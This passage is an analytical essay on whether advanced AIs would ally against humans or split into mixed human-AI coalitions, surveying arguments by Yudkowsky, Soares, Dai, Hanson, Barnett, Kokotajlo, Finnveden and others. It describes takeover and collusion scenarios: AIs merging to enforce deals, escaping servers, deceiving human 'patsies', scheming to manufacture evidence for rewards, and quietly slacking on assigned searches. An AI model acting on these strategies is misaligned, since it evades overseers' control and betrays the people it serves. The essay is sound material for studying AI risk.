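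Similarity is also easy to fake. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high similarity scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them the scores came from comparing random coin tosses. An enemy could exploit this by sending an AI false evidence that the two were alike.

Models can also become less cooperative when they are told they are facing a copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models contribute up to 10 points per round to a shared pot, and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. When both players were told to put the common good first, all four models gave less if they were also told they faced a copy, with GPT-4o giving 2.3 points less per round. But when Claude Sonnet 4 had selfish instructions and its partner had cooperative ones, being told it faced a copy led Claude to give 3.9 points more. Most of these differences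 fell below one point after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name, so we can't rely much on either effect.

### Copies in opposing armies

Suppose two countries at war use the same model, one under licence and the other with stolen weights. Each copy plans attacks for its country's army, and each finds out about the other. Which side each copy takes might depend on their shared origin, its aims or its current task.

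*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes how much agents want to cooperate from the conditions that enable them to. A shared origin mainly helps provide those conditions. Copies of an AI could predict much of each other's reasoning, and might even settle on a secret signal without discussing it. But this wouldn't give them a reason to cooperate. Chess programs routinely play against copies of themselves, and each copy tries to win.

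Kulveit suggests an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. If you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make your hands sword-fight, you will struggle to have a real fight because each hand "knows" too much about what the other is about to do. But your hands share a brain, whereas the two copies receive different orders and reports, so they would know each other's habits but not each other's current plans.

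Whether the copies have any reason to cooperate depends on their aims. Some aims refer to the agent that holds them, as in "my user wins". Two copies can share this aim word for word and still be opponents, because "my user" refers to a different person for each copy. Other aims are about the world and mean the same thing no matter which copy holds them.

| Aim that both copies hold | What they would do |
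|---|---|
| My user wins | Fight each other |
| I keep running | Serve whoever can keep each of them running |
| Copies of this model survive somewhere | Care little who wins, if copies exist elsewhere |
| As few people as possible die | Try to stop or limit the war, if they can trust each other |
| The first country wins | Both help the first country, so the second has a traitor |

Developers train models to do what their users ask, so copies of one model working for opposing armies would normally each plan their own army's attacks. If the copies get all their aims from these instructions, sharing weights or a persona will not unite them. They might unite only if training had also given them aims about the world strong enough to override their orders.

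Shared aims may still not be enough. Two copies on opposing sides of a war could both want to save lives but disagree about whose victory would save more, because each sees mainly its own side's reports. Each would also have to verify that the other was a copy with the same aims, since an army could fine-tune its copy to want something else and then have it send friendly messages to the enemy's copy.

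The copies might also limit the war without forming an alliance. If the developer had trained the model never to help attack hospitals, both copies might refuse such orders, and their commanders could mistake this for a conspiracy between the AIs. Even copies that wanted only their own users to win might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If bombing each other's cities would leave both countries worse off, each copy might hold back because it expected the other to reach the same conclusion. This reasoning would not apply to a battle that one side must win and the other must lose.

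If two opposing armies used copies of the same AI, an army that distrusted its copy could keep training it on secret material until it no longer reasoned like the enemy's. That would make it harder for the two copies to coordinate, but also harder for the army to use its own copy to predict what the enemy's would recommend.

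## The argument that AIs would ally with one another and exclude humans

Copies of one model in opposing armies might refrain from bombing each other's cities because each expects the other to reason as it does. Some writers on AI risk expect far more cooperation than this, with very capable AIs joining forces against humans even if the AIs came from different developers and wanted different things. In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world of humans and twenty superintelligent AIs, each with its own aims. He thought the twenty AIs would obviously cooperate with one another but not with humans.

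The argument has four premises:

1. Several AIs far exceed humans in ability.
2. These AIs can make deals with one another that they can trust.
3. Humans can't take part in such deals.
4. Including humans would cost the AIs more than it brought them.

If all four are true, every AI does better by allying with other AIs than with people, so the conflict is between AIs and humans. The AIs don't have to like one another or see themselves as a group. Each would leave the alliance for a better offer, but humans couldn't make one.

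### Whether several AIs would outgrow humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer version of the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't sure there would be several powerful AIs. One might get so far ahead that it controlled everything, and they count all instances working towards the same end as one AI. In their view, humans would be no safer under a single AI. They discuss rival AIs because other people hope that rivals would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that these laws would also protect humans.

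The claim that AIs would far exceed humans is easier to dispute, at least for the first AIs capable of plotting against their developers. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse any deal, but that a weaker one might accept for lack of a better option. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, neither humans nor an early AI can be confident that later AIs will share their aims, so both have reason to fear a takeover by a later AI. An early AI might therefore help humans prevent such a takeover in return for some share of the future.

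Humans may have only a short time to make useful deals with AIs. The *taxonomy* describes a case where a single leap in ability takes a developer's AIs from being so easy to control that deals are unnecessary to being so strong that deals no longer work. If ability grows more slowly, humans have longer to find an AI that still needs their help.

### How rival AIs could trust each other

Rivals sometimes fight because they can't enforce an agreement not to. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of beating country B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless it landed on ten. But if B won the roll, nothing would stop A from attacking. Between the roll and the war, A would have a 99% chance of taking over B, which gives B a strong reason to refuse the deal.

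This example comes from the discussion of a 2019 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thinks AIs will probably be able to coordinate much more easily than humans can. For example, because AIs are software, two of them could let each other inspect how they make decisions, whereas people have to judge a stranger's honesty from reputation and behaviour. If each AI could see that the other would keep an agreement, they wouldn't need a court to enforce it.

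Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs too complicated to read could redesign themselves to be easier to check. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI could also change its own aims to get better at making promises, bargaining and resisting blackmail. This would work only if other agents could observe at least part of those aims.

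An AI could get around inspection by offering an honest version of itself for study while a different version ran its factories. Two AIs could avoid this problem by jointly building a third whose aims combined theirs. They would watch each other build it, then hand over their money, machines and weapons to it, so that neither had anything left to cheat with.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to a merger between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners of a larger company find it harder to make managers and staff serve their interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could build a successor with exactly the goals they had agreed on.

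Two AIs that built a shared successor would still have to decide what goal to give it. One participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that the successor might ignore whichever aim was harder to satisfy. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a gram of steel makes either two paperclips or one staple. If they tell the successor to make as many objects as possible, it will make only paperclips. Giving staples more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the successor will make only paperclips if a staple counts for less than two paperclips, and only staples if it counts for more. The AIs would do better to divide the steel, but then they would have to bargain over the shares, as humans would.

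Critics of Dai's essay doubted that AIs would be so easy to read, because a neural network's aims may be spread through it and impossible to separate from the rest. Dai replied that AIs with separable aims might be nearly as intelligent, and would outcompete the others because they could merge. One critic also thought AIs might find it harder than humans to punish cheating, because an AI that breaks a contract can copy itself to another country, whereas a person has a body that the police can find. AIs might also differ from one another more than humans do, making it harder for them to predict each other, though similar training would reduce these differences.

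Dai's more general answer was that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that some of these will be much better at cooperating than humans are. That seems likely in the long run, but the argument doesn't establish when it would happen. Today's AIs can't merge in this way. If AIs' ability to cooperate improves gradually, the first ones strong enough to threaten humans might still have little reason to trust one another.

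The exclusion argument also has a problem of timing. Thane Ruthenis, who defends it, accepts that AIs under human supervision could not build their successor immediately. Ruthenis expects them to get rid of the humans first, knowing that they could reach a fair settlement among themselves afterwards, and thinks that if states can manage treaties, superintelligent AIs could surely manage this. But during the takeover they could rely only on one another's promises, unless they could already read one another's minds.

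### Why humans might have no part in the deal

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI inviting humans to help oversee the construction of a successor that both could trust. Humans would probably not be skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. An AI could teach them these skills, but Ruthenis sees no reason why it would, since it would have to share the gains with each extra party to the deal.

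Ruthenis also argues, without relying on mind reading, that the parties that can communicate most easily get the most chances to defend their interests. Suppose a government offers AI A a reward for helping it against AI B. By the time A next meets the government, it has negotiated with B thousands of times. A has mentioned the offer to win a concession, B has worked out what is going on and made a better offer, and the two have settled. Ruthenis compares such AIs to oligarchs who fear and hate one another but still exploit the same population together.

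Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, raised a counterexample in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. They also depend on other people for their fees and licences. So easy communication may help the powerful band together, but it isn't enough to make them turn on the people they work for.

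AIs can negotiate only if their owners give them the opportunity. One of Ruthenis's critics described an AI that checks a hospital patient's treatment plan, loses all memory of it and then checks the structure of a building. Such an AI would not know who had sent a request or what it had agreed to a moment earlier. This restriction would make a conspiracy much harder but would also make the AI useless for long projects, so many owners would not accept it.

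Humans could send their own AIs to negotiate for them, but an AI that its owners can shut down or alter is a poor partner for a merger, because the owners could undo whatever it agreed to. Dai points out that such an AI would seemingly be unable to merge with one that could not be corrected in the same way. If merging brings a large advantage, obedient AIs will lose to disobedient ones, and the owners of obedient AIs will be tempted to give up control to keep up.

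People still make deals with parties whose minds they can't read. For example, a buyer who distrusts a seller can pay on delivery. The *taxonomy* is most optimistic about buying things that humans can check immediately, such as evidence that an AI has been working against its developer. An AI's promise never to seize power is much harder to check.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) suggested that an AI might help humans defeat two rival AIs in return for 80% of everything humanity could ever reach, because this would be more than it would get from a three-way split with the rivals. Ruthenis replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once the rivals were gone because it would have no further use for them. In Ruthenis's view, any tools the AI supplied for holding it to its word would contain flaws that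 humans would miss. This is a serious objection to any deal that leaves one AI in charge. It is weaker if humans get what they need before the AI gets its reward, or if several AIs remain that could punish one another.

### What humans would add to an alliance

Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that other AIs would refuse to deal with an AI because it stole from humans, since nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. They also compare humans living among AIs to mice in a city whose laws give the mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that we can't say when or how the city's human residents would take over, but we can be fairly sure that the mice would not keep control.

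The comparison works only if humans have as little to offer as mice do. Unlike mice, humans can sign contracts, run power stations and threaten to destroy them. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that shared laws might also protect humans, but Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

A numerical example clarifies how much humans would have to offer. Suppose two AIs, A and B, and humanity, H, can form any alliance.

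| Alliance | What it gets |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 20 |
| H alone | 0 |
| A and B | 90 |
| A and H, or B and H | 50 |
| All three | 95 |

A split of the 95 is stable if no party could do better alone and no pair could do better without the third. A and B can get 90 without H, so they won't accept less than 90 between them, which leaves H at most 5. A and H can get 50 together, so B can have at most 45, and A can have at most 45 for the same reason. These limits add up to exactly 95, so the only stable split is 45 for A, 45 for B and 5 for H.

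In this split, A and B together get 90, the same as they would get without H. If dealing with humans takes any effort or brings any risk, the AIs have no reason to include them.

Now suppose that either AI could get 70 with H's help. A and B can then have at most 25 each, and H still at most 5. These limits add up to only 55, so some pair can do better by leaving, however the three share the 95. If the split is 45, 45 and 5, H can offer A 55 and keep 15. B, left with 20, can offer H 25 and keep 45. A, left with 20, can offer B 55 and keep 35. H, left with nothing, can then start bidding again.

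The AIs' alliance becomes unstable well before H's help is worth this much. With the other numbers unchanged, no split is stable once an AI and H can get more than 50 together. So even AIs that trust each other completely won't necessarily stay allied against humans. But humans could still be shut out, because if A and B merge permanently while H is excluded, H can't bid for either of them again. The ability to make a permanent deal quickly may then matter more than the size of anyone's offer.

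Humans could raise the value of their help by controlling things the AIs need. If people control the electricity supply or run the only factories that make advanced chips, an AI allied with them can grow while its rival can't. An AI with human partners could also own property openly and use banks and courts, whereas an outlawed AI would have to hide its wealth. This advantage lasts only until the AIs have their own supplies. Humans may never have it if they can't act together, because a chip factory in one country is of little use to a government in another that wants to bargain with an AI.

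The example also assumes that neither AI cares what happens to H. D'Angelo thought that powerful AIs probably would place some value on humans, and that preserving humanity would be easy for them. Yudkowsky agreed that even slight concern would be enough, since running copies of human minds on a small computer would take AIs almost no resources. But he objected that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably has such concern. If just one of the twenty AIs had it, though, that AI could demand the safety of humans as a condition of joining. The others might well agree, because they would give up so little.

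Even without that concern, AIs that left humans out of a deal would not necessarily kill them. D'Angelo thought it would be much easier to stop people from building rival AIs than to exterminate humanity. Another participant replied that killing an opponent is the easiest way to stop it from doing anything, if one side has a large enough advantage.

### Whether humans could win over one of the AIs

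In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that several superintelligent AIs, none of them aligned with humans, would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. The researcher Tom Davidson replied, "Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?" He argued that humans could openly offer deals, and a single AI that accepted could inform on all the others.

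The more AIs there are, the better the chance that one will inform on the others. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden considers three AIs that decide independently, each with a 20% chance of cooperating with humans, which gives about a 49% chance that at least one cooperates. If a better offer raises each AI's chance to 35%, that rises to about 73%. But AIs with similar training may not decide independently. If all three always make the same choice, the chance of finding an informer is no higher than with one AI.

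Each member of a large conspiracy also stands to gain less. If twenty AIs expect to share everything equally after a takeover, each would get at most 5%. Humans could beat that by credibly offering 6% to the first informer, although they might be shocked at having to give up even 6% of the whole future.

Davidson also argued that humans are in a better position to make promises because they can use legal institutions that they want to preserve for other reasons. AIs planning a takeover intend to lie and break the law, which gives their partners good reason to doubt them. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have won. Finnveden replied that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He would consider a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if ensuring this proved very difficult.

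The example with A, B and H shows how much trust matters. Suppose A would get 45 from an alliance with B if B keeps its word, and 20 from any alliance in which its partner cheats. A trusts B completely but thinks humans have only a 50% chance of keeping their word. H would then have to offer A more than 70 to win it over, but 70 is all that A and H can get together, even in the version more favourable to humans. If A trusts B no more than it trusts humans, an offer slightly above 45 is enough.

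Human promises to AIs aren't very credible at present, because AIs aren't legal persons and can't enforce a contract in court. The *taxonomy* gives the example of an AI that receives a bank account and all its passwords but must still fear someone taking the money back. Other humans might not object, because they wouldn't expect to be next. *Beyond Control* summarises a proposal by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to address this by giving AIs rights like those of companies, including to own property and make contracts.

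An AI may also doubt that an offer is real. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI* points out that people routinely lie to AIs to test them. An AI that has learned this may assume that an offer of money for a confession is another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a proposal that companies attach a special tag to genuine offers and never use it when they are lying. Under the proposal, companies would also compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests.

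Transformer also describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid as promised. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is therefore some evidence that AIs will respond to offers, but little evidence that money will persuade them. It also didn't test whether an AI would betray an alliance with other AIs, since Claude wasn't part of one.

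A large offer loses much of its value if the AI doubts it. In his *Notes*, Finnveden imagines humans sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources. He supposes that there is a 50% chance they would keep the promise, and that the AI would halve the offer's value again because it couldn't verify what it was told. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of all future resources to the AI. That might deter an AI with a 10% chance of taking everything, but not one with a 50% chance.

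An AI that needed less, or disliked risk, would be easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for instance, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI might choose a modest but reliable payment over a risky rebellion, whatever its other aims. The proposal requires developers to instil this attitude in an AI after failing to give it the aims they intended, but risk aversion may be easier to teach than human values.

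Humans might never offer AIs enough to prevent a takeover. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that they would, even if a credible promise of a large share of all future resources would be enough. Davidson pointed out that not everyone has to agree, since a few people could make an offer on their own. A few people could offer money, but they can't easily give an AI legal rights that later governments will respect, and a company that promised an AI a tenth of all future resources wouldn't own them.

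If an AI did come forward, humans would have to decide whether to believe it, since it might falsely accuse its rivals to get rid of them. Rewards could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer notes that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own past scheming might scheme to create evidence it could sell.

Finnveden expects that AIs will eventually become so capable that humans probably can't judge which of them are misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson thinks some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's servers. AIs that were plotting together and feared an informer would have to avoid any plan that another AI could expose with such evidence, which would limit what they could do. Humans who couldn't tell which of two AIs was lying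 might shut down both, but an AI that expected this would have good reason not to report the other.

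## The argument that the sides would mix humans and AIs

Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett see no reason why an AI that learned of a plot by other AIs against humans should side with the plotters merely because they were AIs too. Hanson asked for patience about AI risk in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022). In a later comment, collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, he accepted that AIs would get powerful but doubted that they would "naturally form a coalition" against humans. In January 2024, Barnett wrote in the comments on *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that he expected future struggles for power to divide the world along lines other than human versus AI.

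Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it has roughly four premises:

1. Superior ability doesn't turn a set of agents into a coalition.
2. AIs will differ in their aims, owners and roles.
3. Trade, work and law will tie AIs to humans.
4. Anyone plotting against humans must recruit AIs, and each recruit may expose the plot.

If all four are true, AIs will have rivals among other AIs and partners among humans, so serious conflicts will probably be between sides that include both humans and AIs.

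### Whose quarrels?

Barnett predicts that AIs will have quarrels of their own, which will split humans too. Barnett distinguishes this from the prediction that AIs will join the quarrels humans already have, so that American AIs would face Chinese ones, and does not assert the latter.

Suppose the law lets AIs own property, and they disagree about whether a copy owes the debts of the AI it was copied from. AIs that lend money say it does, and AIs that make many copies of themselves say it doesn't. People with savings in the lenders' banks would have reason to support the lenders, and firms that employ the copies to support the copies. American and Chinese AIs could be on the same side, so a government could not infer from Barnett's prediction that its own AIs would stay loyal to it.

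The first prediction assumes much less than the second. It requires only that armies keep using AIs, whether or not the AIs care who wins. The second requires AIs to have aims of their own and enough freedom to pursue them.

### Why clever people don't unite

Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't try. Barnett says this is because few of them identify with clever people as a group, and because their goals differ too much for such an alliance to be much use. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he made a similar comparison with genetically engineered humans, who might come to outdo ordinary people at everything, including persuasion and deceit. Even so, he would expect them mostly to work within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government.

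These comparisons support the first premise, but clever people lack some of the reasons to unite that AIs might have. They have parents and children who are less clever than they are, and they depend on other people to grow their food. There is also no obvious place to draw the line, so anyone who tried to organise the cleverest tenth of the population would face objections from people just below the cutoff. The line between humans and AIs is much sharper, and by Caselli and Coleman's reasoning a sharp line makes it easier for winners to keep losers out. Besides greater ability, Yudkowsky's argument for an alliance of AIs requires that AIs can trust one another's promises and that humans have little to offer.

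Barnett also accuses writers on AI risk of treating AIs as more alike than they are. Psychologists call this out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own. His example is a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which "Alex" sometimes refers to one copy of a model and sometimes to all the copies. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly objects that Holden Karnofsky, in arguing that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, takes for granted that a vast population of AIs can coordinate smoothly.

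Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming this for the sake of argument, so he hasn't missed the question. Even where the charge of prejudice is fair, it only explains why an author might overlook differences between AIs, and it isn't evidence of how large those differences are. Two copies of one model are more alike than any two people, and someone prejudiced against AIs could be right about that.

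Neither side has much direct evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't filled with evidence for the claim in its title. Barnett's own prediction about coalitions also rests largely on analogies.

### Many owners, but perhaps one training run

Hanson bases the second premise on how companies sell AI. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he expects many organisations to supply many AIs, each competing with several others that are about as good. The organisations and their customers would roughly choose the values their AIs act on and would suffer most of the harm when they chose badly, so they would have good reason to test for misbehaviour. In his view, the worst failures would resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and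 would usually leave the rest of the world unharmed.

The commenter who proposed the escaped AI case objected that the AIs inside one laboratory may all be forks of a single training run. A company's accounting, research and security AIs could start from the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The commenter thought this might well give them the same values, and added that any two AIs come about in much more similar ways than an AI and a human do.

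This objection is strongest inside one company, where the AIs share an owner and an origin. It doesn't explain why one company's AIs would join another's. If only one company's AIs rebelled, they might face all of humanity and every other company's AIs. One side would contain no humans, so the sides would not be strictly mixed, but most of the world's AIs could still be on the human side.

Barnett accepts that AIs may cooperate better with one another than with humans, and he expects some eventually to coordinate with each other far better than humans do. But he thinks this ability will grow gradually, vary from one AI to another and not follow automatically from intelligence. He also expects that humans will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only somewhat better than people do, so humans would never face perfectly united AIs while still in charge. The commenter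 agreed that people often overestimate how unified AIs will be, and thought the remaining disagreement was perhaps only about emphasis and degree.

Barnett's answer postpones the problem but doesn't solve it. If AIs learn to coordinate very well only after humans have given up control, humans will have much less power than they do now when they face any united group the AIs form.

Kokotajlo doubts that AIs would need any special ability to coordinate in order to stage a coup. In the discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, he argues that people have organised plenty of coups, and that AIs no better at coordinating would more likely than not attempt one once they had a high chance of success. He adds that the humans and all the other AIs might instead gang up on one AI and defeat it, but they would then have to choose their next victim. As AIs gained power, humans would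 at some point become a burden to their own side. Kokotajlo expects each AI faction to start out with human "patsies", won over by very persuasive lies, and to get rid of them once the AIs have settled their conflict.

Kokotajlo agrees that the sides may be mixed at first, but expects the mixture not to last. How long it lasts depends on what humans contribute and whether AIs would lose anything by discarding them.

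### Trade, work and law

Barnett thinks no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs whose aims differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy property with what they earn. Because people and AIs can each specialise in what they do relatively well, both can gain from trade even if AIs are better at everything. He blames wars less on clashing values than on the failure of institutions that normally keep the peace. Agents who disagree about almost everything can live under the same laws, as people in most countries already do.

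Hanson illustrates the same idea with pensioners. Working adults could kill them all and take their property, just as a coalition of many AIs "and their allies" could do to most humans. Hanson thinks fear protects pensioners more than kindness does. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who starts one seizure has to worry about being the victim of the next.

Nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner, which gives workers a reason to protect pensioners. Humans would lack this advantage because no AI expects to become human. But an AI can expect to become obsolete, and if it helps to rob humans because they are no longer useful, it sets a precedent that newer AIs could apply to it. AIs that own property and expect to be overtaken therefore have a selfish reason to defend the rights of the less capable. An AI that expects to improve itself forever, or that doesn't mind being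 replaced, has no such reason.

The third premise also becomes weaker as human work loses its value. If an AI that does a person's job costs $1 an hour to run, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it. Barnett is right that there could still be trade, but the person couldn't live on the wage, and an AI would lose little by ending the trade. People with nothing to sell but their labor would also lose much of their political influence, because strikes don't work when nobody needs the workers' labor.

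In a similar forecast, Hanson divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. As AIs become more capable, the first two groups grow richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. He expects AIs to earn little more than it costs to run them, because they are easy to copy, and concludes that humans could live well by owning land, energy and hardware. To protect those who own little, he suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

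In that world, owners would be tied to AIs by property, while most other people would have hardly any ties to them. The most likely conflict might then be between owners with their AIs and everyone else, perhaps with whatever AIs they could hire. Ownership also depends on enforcement. In his essay on Hanson's views, Joe Carlsmith objects that Hanson too readily assumes that laws protecting humans will still hold once AIs have most of the "hard power". If the police and the army consist largely of AIs, owners can rely on their property rights only as far as those AIs are willing to enforce them.

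Kokotajlo's colonial comparisons led to a further dispute about how much it matters that humans build AIs. He had compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Its people forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas, a restriction that represents how humans may be unable to keep up with AIs. Cliffs protect the island from invasion, so Europeans can enter only with permission, as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. By 1800 they outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, however gradual and peaceful the change had been.

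The story is more persuasive about who would end up in control than about who would be on each side in a war. Mexican Texas is a similar real case. Mexico let American settlers in from the early 1820s, and within about a decade they outnumbered the Mexican residents. The settlers rebelled in 1835 and declared independence the next year. Some Mexican residents fought alongside them, including Juan Seguín, who later became mayor of San Antonio. In 1842 Seguín fled to Mexico after settlers accused him of treason. The rebellion had Mexicans on both sides, as Hanson and Barnett would expect, but Kokotajlo could point to Seguín's later flight.

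### Each recruit can expose the plot

People who want to overthrow a government have to tell others about their plan, and any of those people may go to the police. Barnett expects AIs to face the same difficulty, because an AI can't assume that another AI shares its intentions. He adds that an AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people has no strong reason to join the deceivers, because it won't necessarily think of itself as an AI fighting against humans.

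Approaching many AIs is risky for plotters even if each one is very reliable. If each AI has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, and they decide independently, the plotters have a 90% chance of approaching ten without being reported but only a 37% chance of approaching a hundred. As with Finnveden's potential informers, the number of AIs makes no difference if they always decide alike, as forks of one training run might, so the objection to the second premise also weakens the fourth. Plotters could also reduce the risk by choosing recruits carefully or inspecting their aims first.

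A commenter called Nick K. replied to Barnett that his argument assumes many robustly aligned AIs, and agreed that these would make a takeover less likely. Barnett expects such AIs because he thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy. He argues that judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, so people could check an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, then use it to help check a cleverer one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt answered that this would seem to let GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. He cited research in which such chains helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

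Nick K.'s objection is slightly overstated, because an AI that isn't aligned with humans might still inform for a reward, as Davidson argued. But if most AIs are indifferent to human interests, people would be relying on offers of a reward, and an indifferent AI might equally well say nothing and wait to see who wins.

Plots that include humans also depend on secrecy. A general who wants to seize power with the help of AIs must find AIs willing to help and officers who won't talk. The fourth premise is therefore a reason to expect fewer secret coups of every kind. It supports mixed sides only indirectly. If secret coups are rarer, a larger share of conflicts would be open ones between states, companies and other existing organisations, which would already contain both humans and AIs.

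### Whether fear of AI is prejudice

Hanson has a further explanation for why so many people expect AIs to unite. After more than a dozen conversations with people who hold different views on AI risk, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) that their disagreements mostly came down to how strongly each person sided with humans against AIs. He calls this "othering" the AIs, and compares it to partiality for one's own sex, race or country. He says people who feel it more tend to see AIs as less varied, more selfish and deceitful, and better able to organise a violent revolt. They also tend to credit peace among humans to goodwill, whereas he credits law and competition. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him likening worries about AI to worries about admitting too many immigrants or giving young people too much freedom to question tradition.

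Hanson's evidence for partiality is that these opinions tend to occur together, which he would otherwise find puzzling. A simpler explanation is that someone convinced by one argument that AIs are dangerous is likely to find related arguments convincing too. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. The research behind the *Substratism* questionnaire found at most weak links between bias against AI and other prejudices, which makes it less likely that the same people are partial to every group they belong to. But Hanson could still be right that the biases work in similar ways.

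In Carlsmith's (2024) reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future without value. Hanson denies that AIs are worse in either respect, so he concludes that the greater fear is arbitrary favouritism towards humans.

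Carlsmith accepts that people throughout history have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he argues that some differences are dangerous. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you may reasonably want to keep Bob from gaining power. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others with similar fears are worried about what AIs might do. They don't object to minds made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can be happy.

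Carlsmith disputes Hanson's reasons for thinking that AIs will be much like us. Hanson expects developers to design AIs that think and act roughly like people, so that they fit into jobs made for people. Carlsmith thinks we can learn too little about their values from this, since an employee can do a job well for years without sharing the employer's aims.

Hanson's other reason is that future humans will be less like us than we suppose. Human values have changed enormously, and he doesn't think rational argument caused most of the change. Even without AI, our descendants might have values that would horrify us. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, it seems to be a reason to try to influence our descendants' values more, not to worry less about AI. He says he is uneasy about that conclusion and credits Hanson with noticing the tension.

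Whether it is right to favour humans is a separate question from who will side with whom. Barnett argues both for mixed sides and for giving AIs moral weight comparable to that of humans, but someone could accept either view and reject the other. For example, AIs might fight one another with human help even if favouring humans is entirely justified. Barnett has also suggested that if people choose allies for practical reasons, those alive today would do at least as well to side with future AIs as with future humans, because the AIs will probably be far more powerful. This argument from self-interest would appeal to anyone who thought AIs would keep their promises.

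If many people came to share Barnett's moral view, more would be willing to take an AI's side. If people instead denied all AIs property and freedom out of fear, they would give otherwise unrelated AIs a shared grievance. Hanson considers this the main danger of an AI revolt over freedom. He thinks letting AIs go free would cost people little because AI wages would be low, while enslaving AIs that might resent it could provoke great destruction.

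### The escaped AI again

The AI that left OpenAI's servers for North Korea needs a place to run and someone to protect it. On Hanson and Barnett's view, it has no reason to expect either from other AIs merely because they are AIs, so an alliance with a state is unsurprising. It could try to recruit the copies of itself still on OpenAI's servers, but any of them might report it, and the company could assign other AIs to track it down.

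As it stands, though, the example fits the other prediction, not Barnett's, because the AI has joined a human quarrel that began long before it existed. To fit Barnett's prediction, the conflict would have to start among AIs. For instance, the escaped AI might claim that it and all its copies own themselves, while AIs with jobs and savings under American law oppose the claim because it would upset the contracts they depend on. North Korea would then be one of several human groups that took a side, and some Americans might support the escaped AI.

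The commenter who proposed the case agreed that escaped AIs would probably try to ally with humans, and that other people would use AIs against the escaped ones. But the commenter worried that the AIs that hadn't escaped might also have aims that conflicted with their owners', and might not much care which side won. An American AI like this could search for the escaped AI for months without trying very hard. Both sides would include humans and AIs, but the Americans would have fewer allies than they appeared to.

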